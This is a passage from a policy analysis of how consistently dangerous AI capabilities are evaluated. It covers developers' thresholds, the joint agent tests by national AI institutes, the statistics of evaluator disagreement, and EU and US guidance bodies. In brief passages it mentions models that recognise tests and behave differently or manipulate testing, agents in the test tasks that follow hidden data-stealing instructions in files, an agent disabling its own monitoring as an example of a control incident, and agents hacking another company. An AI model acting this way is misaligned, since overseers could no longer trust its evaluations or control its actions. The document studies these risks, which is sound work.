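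These laboratories shared a written method and had no obvious stake in the answer, yet they disagreed more as what they were looking for became scarcer. AI evaluators looking for faint signs of a dangerous capability will probably disagree in a similar way, even if they are all honest and follow the same advisory opinion.

A comparison can also test the laboratories instead of the method, which is called proficiency testing. The organizer sets a reference value and an acceptable standard deviation, then calculates how many standard deviations each laboratory's result is from the reference value. If the reference value is 50 and the standard deviation is 4, a laboratory that reports 60 gets a score of 2.5. Scores up to 2 are satisfactory, scores between 2 and 3 are questionable, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more should find out what went wrong.

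ISO/IEC 17025, another voluntary standard, requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can. Laboratories comply because customers and regulators often insist on accreditation, and an accreditation body checks that they meet the standard. Like agenda decisions before 2020, the standard is voluntary, but others usually demand compliance.

### Why so few fields use identical cases

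Yang needed hundreds of thousands of criminal sentences to estimate how much judges differed. The Basel Committee learned more about disagreement between banks in two weeks by giving 17 of them identical cases. Identical cases also directly measure agreement on the verdict, which compliance tables do not.

Most fields can't easily have several evaluators judge the same case. A court, for example, can't sentence the same defendant ten times. Invented cases take up experts' time and may make them unusually careful, because they know it is a test. The results can also embarrass whoever funds the study, so a body that has told the public its opinions work has little reason to commission one. Banks and laboratories take part in such exercises largely because a law, a supervisor or an accreditation body expects them to.

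Copying a case is easier in AI than in chemistry, because a developer can give ten evaluators access to the same model, while a chemist has to prepare ten identical samples. Government institutes have begun to test the same model. The obstacles are mostly confidentiality and the cost of testing. Agreement would still not prove the evaluators right, and the Basel Committee deliberately did not try to judge which banks were right.

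### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

EU product laws often state only general requirements, for example that a toy must be safe. The European Commission then asks a standards body to work out the details in a harmonised standard. Nobody has to use the standard, but if a company does, authorities presume that it has complied with the law on the points the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company that uses another method must prove that its method meets the law's requirements.

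The presumption rewards companies that follow the text by saving them the trouble and risk of proving their case, so a standard can spread without anyone punishing those who ignore it. A body can't offer that reward if no law backs its opinions.

The EU's Court of Justice has gradually come to treat these standards more like law. In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that damaged a youth center in Dublin. The court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, so the Court of Justice can interpret it. But the Irish judges did not have to follow the standard on how the builder had to prove that the rock was defective. A voluntary text can thus have a single authoritative meaning while local courts still decide each case.

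In Public.Resource.Org v Commission (2024), two nonprofits asked for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, that standards bodies sold. The court ruled that the public interest in access to the law outweighed the bodies' commercial interests. Access matters for consistency because outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed a text they can't read.

### Where the European AI standards stand

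The EU's AI Act relies on the same system. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for it, originally by April 2025. In October 2025 the bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures included a request for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that a month later the Commission was still pressing for "long-overdue" standards.

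Even if the bodies meet the new date, the standards will be about a year and a half late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after the standards are published, the Commission will review whether each one accurately reflects the law. Companies get the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The delay shows that giving a voluntary text legal weight slows its drafting. The drafters must satisfy both the experts and the Commission, and the subject has changed a great deal since they started. An advisory body could publish much faster because its opinions would have no legal weight.

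The standards won't settle how to test for dangerous capabilities. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes them as helping with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice until a harmonised standard for those models exists.

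## How consistently dangerous AI capabilities are evaluated now

Testing laboratories learn how much they disagree by measuring identical samples. AI evaluators have rarely tried this, so most of the evidence on how consistently they judge dangerous capabilities comes from the thresholds that developers publish and the reports they release with new models.

Outsiders can learn more from these documents than they used to, because developers no longer rate every model below the threshold. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level for biology. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed one of the company's verdicts. OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But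 each developer judged its own models, with its own tests, against its own thresholds. Calculating kappa requires two verdicts on the same model, and most models get only one.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

The companies' biological thresholds resemble each other, but their cyber thresholds differ more, and some companies don't have one. OpenAI's announcement of Astra repeated the definition of Critical from the company's *Preparedness Framework*, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the definition of High. The entries for Meta and xAI come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies by the nonprofit SaferAI.

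| Developer | What counts as crossing the line |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing the bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Building working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish given only a general goal |
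| Meta | Automating the entire takeover of a large company network that follows best security practice |
| xAI | A draft set specific thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 dropped them |
| Anthropic | The table of thresholds in its policy has no row for cyberattacks |

Suppose a model can break into a fully patched company network and hold its files for ransom, using only known techniques. The model would fit Meta's description and probably meet OpenAI's High threshold. It might not meet the Critical threshold, because one of OpenAI's conditions requires a new strategy and the other requires exploits for many critical systems. An advisory opinion could help by defining "hardened", which OpenAI uses in both thresholds.

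An advisory opinion can't interpret a threshold that a company hasn't set. Anthropic says it limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and handles legal duties in separate documents. It still tests cyber skills thoroughly, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But this compares two Anthropic models and doesn't settle whether Mythos 5.1 would be Critical by OpenAI's definition.

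xAI shows what can happen when the implementer owns the text. According to Stelling and colleagues, the cyber scores of its Grok 4 model exceeded the thresholds in the draft framework, but the final version had no thresholds left to exceed. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results.

Google DeepMind covers more types of risk than the others, but Stelling and colleagues found that it often makes only loose commitments, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

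### From evidence to verdict

When OpenAI first announced that it might have a model with critical cyber capabilities, it wrote that test results and expert assessments meant it "cannot rule out" that level. This applies the threshold cautiously, by treating a model as having reached it until the evidence shows otherwise.

Anthropic seems to have applied a different standard to its second biological threshold. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company that asked only whether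 it could rule the capability out might have concluded from the same evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) had also just revised the threshold's wording, on 26 May, to more closely track the threat it was worried about. The change may well have been an improvement, and nothing suggests that the company made it to get a particular verdict. Still, anyone comparing Mythos 5 with earlier models has to work out whether a difference in verdicts comes from the model or from the new wording.

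The evidence behind these verdicts is hard to reproduce. The verdict on Mythos 5.1 that MCNAIR reviewed rests mostly on red-teaming by human experts, who try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its responses. Other experts would ask different questions. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers the most capable models and leaves out important information, although a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for more reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

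Outside testers sometimes confirm a developer's assessment. METR tested Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic that it remained well below the company's engineers at automating AI research. The agreement is reassuring, but this was an easier case than the biological one, which Anthropic found much less clear.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each criterion one of seven marks between 0% and 100%. The last column below covers how a company sets its risk tolerance and thresholds, the part closest to testing.

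| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a central body could write a much better text than most companies have now by combining existing practices.

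The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do or how well they do it. They are also partly out of date, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third with 24%, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose.

It is hard to know how much other readers would agree with the scores. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the first two researchers scored different criteria, comparing their scores doesn't measure how often two people would agree. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might differ, and they publish their reasons for all 780 scores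 so that readers can check them.

Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They explain that they counted only written commitments, while the other raters also counted research and model reports. This explanation is reasonable, but readers still get conflicting answers about which company is more careful.

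### The joint tests by government institutes

The best evidence on repeated testing comes from an international network of government AI institutes, which Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US set up in November 2024. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) lists joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that the second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

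The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Nine members took part, all except the US, and their main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rate particular models. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information, and the other covered cyberattacks.

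### Fraud and leaks

Singapore's institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. Others were innocent requests in which, for example, a file contained hidden instructions to steal data. The larger model behaved safely on 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14% to 35%.

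One institute ran all the main tests, so differences in setup couldn't affect the results. The other institutes graded the transcripts and still disagreed about whether it is harmful to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some graders forced every transcript into pass or fail, while others more readily marked transcripts "not applicable".

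Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks, but Seah and colleagues don't report how often the graders agreed. That figure could have been a rare measurement of agreement between national institutes. One small clue is that the French appendix gives the larger model's English pass rate as 60%, while the Canadian one gives 57.1%. The gap is only four or five tasks, and the institutes may have treated the "not applicable" cases differently.

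The exercise did measure agreement between human and AI graders, since two AI models also graded every transcript. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The human graders passed about 35% of tasks. An AI grader that passed the same share at random would have agreed with them 54.5% of the time, so disagreement of 15% gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.67, and disagreement of 41% gives about 0.10. These kappas are rough because the AI graders usually passed more tasks than the humans did.

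Partial compliance was a common reason human and AI graders disagreed. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it, but an AI grader sometimes passed it because it hadn't finished the task. An advisory opinion could settle in one sentence how to grade these cases. The institutes had already rewritten the graders' instructions once during the exercise to define passes as well as failures.

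### Cyberattacks

The UK, the EU and Australia ran the cyber tests on two open models, E and F. The tasks were hacking puzzles, 40 hard ones from the Cybench set and 79 easier ones from the Intercode set. The three institutes first agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task and a limit on how much text a model could process. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and 11% of the Cybench puzzles, while Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Two evaluators who had both promised to "test hacking ability" could therefore have reported scores of about 68% and 11% for the same model. Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 sets of safety tests, so evaluators can easily choose different ones.

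Most other settings had less effect than the institutes expected. The main exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On Intercode, Model E's average score was 39% lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest, while Model F's hardly changed, probably because other settings limited its randomness. The list of key findings at the end of the report swaps the two models by mistake.

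The models solved more of Cybench when they were allowed more tokens (pieces of words), but only up to a point. At 150,000 tokens they had solved barely 5% of it, about half of what they eventually managed. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million added almost nothing. An evaluator who set a low limit would have missed much of their ability on the hard tasks.

Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

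Today's best models are far more capable than E and F, so they may work around missing files more easily. They also need harder tests, which have more parts that can break.

### Chance

A model often gets a different result when it retries a task. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same with 39.

This alone can make two careful evaluators disagree. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least 10 of 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60%, so it has a 60% chance of solving each task. Two evaluators each run the identical test once. Each has an 87.2% chance of seeing 10 or more successes and a 12.8% chance of seeing fewer. They reach different verdicts when one sees a high score and the other a low one:

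2 × 0.872 × 0.128 ≈ 0.22

The evaluators disagree about 22% of the time, even though they agree on the definition, the method and everything else. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, each evaluator's chance of a misleadingly low score falls below 2%, and they disagree only about 3% of the time.

More tasks don't always help, as the other rows below show.

| The model's true success rate | Disagreement with 20 tasks | Disagreement with 100 tasks |
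|---|---|---|
| 60% for both evaluators | 22% | 3% |
| 50% for both evaluators | 48% | 50% |
| 60% for one, 45% for the other | 57% | 81% |

If the true rate is exactly at the threshold, the verdict is close to random however long the test is. In the last row, the second evaluator puts less effort into elicitation, so the model solves 45% of tasks instead of 60%. Changing only the temperature caused a larger drop in Model E. A longer test makes the two evaluators more likely to disagree here, because each measures a different success rate more precisely.

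The 22% is somewhat high for evaluators who share the same 20 tasks, because it assumes that every task is equally uncertain. If the model instead always solved seven tasks, never solved three, and had an even chance on the other ten, its average would still be 60%, and about half the tasks would be unstable, as in Intercode. The evaluators would then disagree only about 10% of the time. If each drew a different 20 tasks from a large pool, they would again disagree 22% of the time, because chance would also affect which tasks each one drew.

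Evaluators also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, the task counts as 0.3 when they take the average. If they ask whether the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, the task counts as solved about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The second method suits an attacker who can keep trying without penalty, while the first suits one who would be caught after a single failure. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider using the second method.

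### Different tests of the same models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few mistakes but also gave few useful answers. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Which company's models did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The tests mostly covered behavior, not dangerous capabilities, and each company used its own tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether two evaluators would get the same result from the same test.

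Evaluators can also disagree when each uses a sound test. For example, two models could tie on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, but average 65% and 82% when another evaluator gives them realistic work and grades it by hand.

A threshold based on the index would treat the two models alike, but only the second model would exceed a threshold of 75% on the hand-graded tasks. An evaluator who used the index and one who graded by hand would therefore disagree about one of the models without either making a mistake. The hand-graded tasks probably better capture what a threshold is meant to measure, since attackers also need to finish real work, but they are slower and their results depend on the grader's standards.

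### What guidance can remove

Differences in wording are the easiest to remove. An opinion could define a hardened target and specify whether partial compliance is a failure, how to count repeated attempts, and whether a developer should treat a model as above the threshold when it can't rule the capability out. Companies would still have to accept these answers, and the last could be expensive for them.

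The number of tasks is nearly as easy to standardize. An opinion could set a minimum and ask developers to publish the number of tasks and attempts with every score. Five attempts per task may be enough, since Seah and colleagues found that ten reduced the uncertainty only slightly more. Running more tasks costs money, but any outsider can check whether a developer has run them.

Guidance can narrow the differences in elicitation but shouldn't try to make every evaluator use identical settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, advises evaluators to always grade outputs in the same way. But to find the most a model can do, they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable. The temperature results support this, since a high setting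 would have made Model E look much weaker but left Model F's results about the same.

An opinion would therefore do better to prescribe how evaluators look for the best settings. Seah and colleagues recommend first trying several settings on a few typical tasks, and raising the text limit until further increases stop helping. An opinion could also list basic techniques, since even careful companies miss some of them. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out simple techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

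The institutes' guidance covers automatically graded tests. It doesn't yet cover the hardest cases, which are tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, expert judgments and the interpretation of results. Developers' conclusions about dangerous capabilities depend heavily on these. The institutes plan to work on agents next.

Guidance can't remove chance, but it can make one kind of mistake more likely than the other. In the example with 20 tasks, suppose a developer could clear a model only if it solved five or fewer. A model exactly at the threshold would score that low about 2% of the time. Two evaluators would both flag a model with a 60% success rate more than 99% of the time. They would disagree more often about weaker models, including nearly half the time about a model with a 30% success rate. Those disagreements would lead to some unnecessary safeguards, which seems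 better than releasing a dangerous model without them.

Models that suspect a test are a bigger problem. In the fraud tests, an agent that had created a fake identity and filled in an application for a US Social Security number added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven such cases in English. They blame unrealistic tools for most of these cases, which guidance could improve, but in some the suspicion didn't seem to come from the tools. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could get different scores from two evaluators because one built a more convincing set-up. If it recognized both tests, the evaluators might agree and both be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

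Evaluators also can't publish everything they test. A list of good questions about biological weapons could help someone build a weapon, and developers could train their models on the answers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but not about sensitive biological and cyber material. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests that Vanschoren describes, mixes public and private questions for a similar reason. Two evaluators could follow the same opinion exactly and still write private questions of different difficulty, which would have the effect shown in the last row of the table.

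A trusted institution could reduce this problem by giving several evaluators the same secret questions, or by running the test itself and sending out the transcripts, as Singapore's institute did. But it could do that with an unreleased model only if the developer gave it access.

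## Bodies that already issue non-binding guidance on AI evaluation

The institutes that ran the joint tests, the European Commission, US agencies and the industry's own association all now publish guidance for AI evaluators, and none of them can order a developer to follow it. In the EU, though, the guidance explains a law that the Commission can enforce with fines. In the US, no federal law backs the guidance on testing, and any legal requirements come from a few states.

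### Law and guidance in the European Union

The AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Under Article 55, companies with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. These duties are binding, but the Act doesn't explain how to test whether a model could help a novice build a weapon.

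Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with dangerous capabilities, and that chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

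artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes what those companies promise. Each must write a safety framework that gives reasons for the points in development at which it will test. It must build risk scenarios and choose suitable tests, which can include benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and uplift studies with people. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced models, normally including versions with few safeguards. Before release, it has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers that it has defined itself, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

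The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, but each company chooses its own. Suppose two developers use the same hacking tasks, both treat a score of 60% as the threshold, and both have a model that scores 50%. Under the Code, one can choose a margin of 5 points, add safeguards only at 55%, and clear its model, while the other chooses a margin of 15 points, adds safeguards at 45%, and doesn't clear its model.

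The AI Office can issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts, and the Commission has published guidelines on key terms in the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) closely resembles the accounting committee's agenda decisions. The October report interprets one of the Code's commitments as a lawyer would, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words and then considering the surrounding text and the purpose. It ends with a checklist.

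The commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, so a developer could complete the checklist without running any extra tests. But the same method would work on the Code's measures for evaluations and safety margins, where developers' verdicts are more likely to differ.

### The AI Act's advisory bodies

Under Article 66 of the EU AI Act, the AI Board may issue "recommendations and written opinions", on its own initiative or at the Commission's request, on any matter relevant to applying the Act consistently, including codes of practice. As written, this is almost exactly the power that a body issuing advisory opinions on AI testing would need.

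The Board has mostly worked on other subjects. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) reports that in March the members discussed national AI strategies, the labelling of AI-generated content and supervised test schemes for new products, and endorsed three reports from a subgroup. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November they shared their experience of AI literacy and prohibited uses, among other topics. Neither account mentions an opinion on testing for dangerous capabilities.

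The AI Board's membership probably explains some of this. The European Data Protection Board needs opinions because its members apply the same law separately. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission itself enforces the rules, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so national authorities have no verdicts on these models to align. Developers are the ones who implement the rules separately, and they don't sit on the AI Board.

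The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, is better placed to advise on testing. It first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a serious risk, the Office can itself evaluate the model. The panel can't compel a developer to do anything, but its advice can start a binding process.

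The Advisory Forum is the broadest of the advisory bodies. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants from companies, universities and civil society, and they give opinions when the Board or the Commission asks. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the AI Office proposed two subjects for advice in November 2026, AI companions and AI agents. Agents would be the more useful choice for consistent testing, since the international institutes' guidance doesn't cover them yet. The Forum first met in June 2026, so it has almost no record to judge.

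### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. These powers cover models released since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

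All of this enforces the Act. A company that signs the Code and departs from it hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it has lost the easiest way to show that it complied. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Christoph notes that other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. In the compliance model, signing lowers a company's costs and not signing raises its chance of trouble.

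If a company offers voluntary commitments while the Office is looking into a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them legally enforceable and close the matter. The Office could use this process to make its interpretation of a vague measure binding on one developer, and other developers might then treat that interpretation as the safe one.

So far the Office has preferred to talk to companies before using its formal powers. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, from the civil society project CADE, reports that the Office expects its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies to intensify and will use those powers when the dialogues aren't enough. The Office soon sent formal questions too. It issued its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk,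 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* that the Office has to enforce against definitions that developers partly set themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation. When a developer decides to stop testing, nobody requires it to disclose that as a decision. This seems right to me, and it means the fallback works much better against a developer that skips a test than against one that runs every test with modest effort and a generous definition.

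Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, but a company also considers how likely a fine is. If Alphabet thought weak elicitation carried a 1% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be about €90 million. Delaying a leading model by two weeks could cost more. The chance of a fine depends on whether the Office has enough staff to spot weak elicitation, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several nonprofits and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their evaluation results.

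### The Signatory Taskforce

Of these bodies, the Signatory Taskforce comes closest to advising developers directly. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which started on 30 January 2026 and is meant to get companies that signed the Code to apply it coherently. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined, as Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*.

On 27 March the Taskforce discussed industry-wide risk forecasts and scenarios for testing harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to influence people against their interests. The Code already requires each company to estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached, and a joint forecast would show where those estimates differ. Shared scenarios would do more for consistency, because developers who used them would run the same test. Producing either is mostly a coordination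 problem, which non-binding guidance handles well.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, turned to what companies can learn by monitoring models after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says the meeting ended with an overview of current initiatives, but mentions no finished forecast or set of scenarios.

The same meeting considered whether a developer may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with few protections, a question on which developers' interests clash. Some safety frameworks allow this through what the Taskforce calls a marginal-risk clause. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase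 the overall risk of severe harm.

Under a clause like this, one company's departure can lead all the others to depart too. If company A releases a model with weak safeguards, company B may weaken its own, and company C can then point to both. Each step could look reasonable, since one more unsafe model adds less danger when several are already available.

The AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This amounts to a very short advisory opinion, and it rules out ordinary competition as an excuse. But CADE's accounts don't define "exceptional" or "appropriate", so two developers could accept the Office's reading and still disagree about whether a particular release by a rival justifies weaker safeguards.

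Evidence that practice changed is hard to find. Two weeks after the meeting, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the Code. But enforcement was due to begin two days later, which explains the timing at least as well as the Taskforce does, and a company can describe its existing practice in the Code's terms without changing it. Even if OpenAI's rewritten framework has a narrower marginal-risk clause, the threat of fines or the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could also explain it.

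A fairer test would compare signatories' clauses before and after 17 July with those of companies that never signed. The AI Office could do this already, because signatories must send it unredacted copies of each framework and record their reasons for every change. Outsiders can compare only what companies publish.

Meta would be the obvious comparison, since it has published a safety framework but hasn't signed the Code. The Chinese developers, who make the best downloadable models, haven't signed it either, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. So even a perfect Taskforce would leave out some of the companies whose releases could trigger other companies' marginal-risk clauses.

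The number of signatories is also uncertain. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU digital rules, reported 29 in February, while the European Commission's list later included 21 plus xAI. Some companies may have withdrawn, which the Commission says they can do at any time, or the two sources may have counted differently.

### Late guidance

The Commission and the Code's drafters have often missed their deadlines. The Code was due under the Act by 2 May 2025 and came out about ten weeks late. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Its final guidelines on transparency were still new when the rules they explain began to apply in August.

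Several AI Board members have asked for longer consultation periods and for simple explanations alongside the technical guidelines, according to minutes the European Commission published in 2025. Longer consultations would slow the drafting further.

If guidance on a law comes late, companies have to comply without it, so each works out its own reading. The guidance then has to change established practice, as the accounting committee's decision on cryptocurrency did.

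### Guidance in the US and the UK

The main American source of guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. Its AI center, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where most others write "AI".

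On 24 November 2026 the center asked for public comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the quantity that most needs a common definition, and clearly specifying who counts as a novice and which baseline to use would remove two sources of disagreement. Evaluators could still disagree about elicitation, and because the guidance is non-binding, a developer could still use the baseline that makes its model look safest.

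The center has also written guidance on accidents during testing. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. For example, an agent switching off its own monitoring to finish a task faster can be a control incident, but not if a hacker tricked it into doing so.

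A definition like this makes separate companies' reports comparable. Without it, one company might count both cases and another only the first, and the company that reported more thoroughly would look more dangerous. Developers could still disagree about which actions are "significant".

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than mandate requirements. AISI has tested and researched the most capable models for three years, so it knows more about elicitation than most outsiders.

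The guidance that the international network of government institutes published in July could also gain some indirect force. Signatories of the EU Code must draw on the network's guidance when they identify risks, if the network has officially endorsed it. But this requirement is about which risks a company looks for, and the July guidance is mostly about how to run a test.

### What the industry writes for itself

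The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that described the emerging agreement on uplift thresholds, also publishes guidance on testing. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests for biological, cyber and other dangerous capabilities, and the Forum presents it as a snapshot of emerging practice across the field.

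Companies that helped write such a text probably already follow most of it. To measure its influence, researchers would need to find recommendations that some members didn't yet follow when the Forum published them. They could look for these by comparing each report with earlier model releases.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" means that the companies risk only their reputations if they break it. But the commitment covers Meta, which the EU Code doesn't.

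### State laws as a fallback

Three American states now have laws on the most capable AI models. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| State law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
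| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
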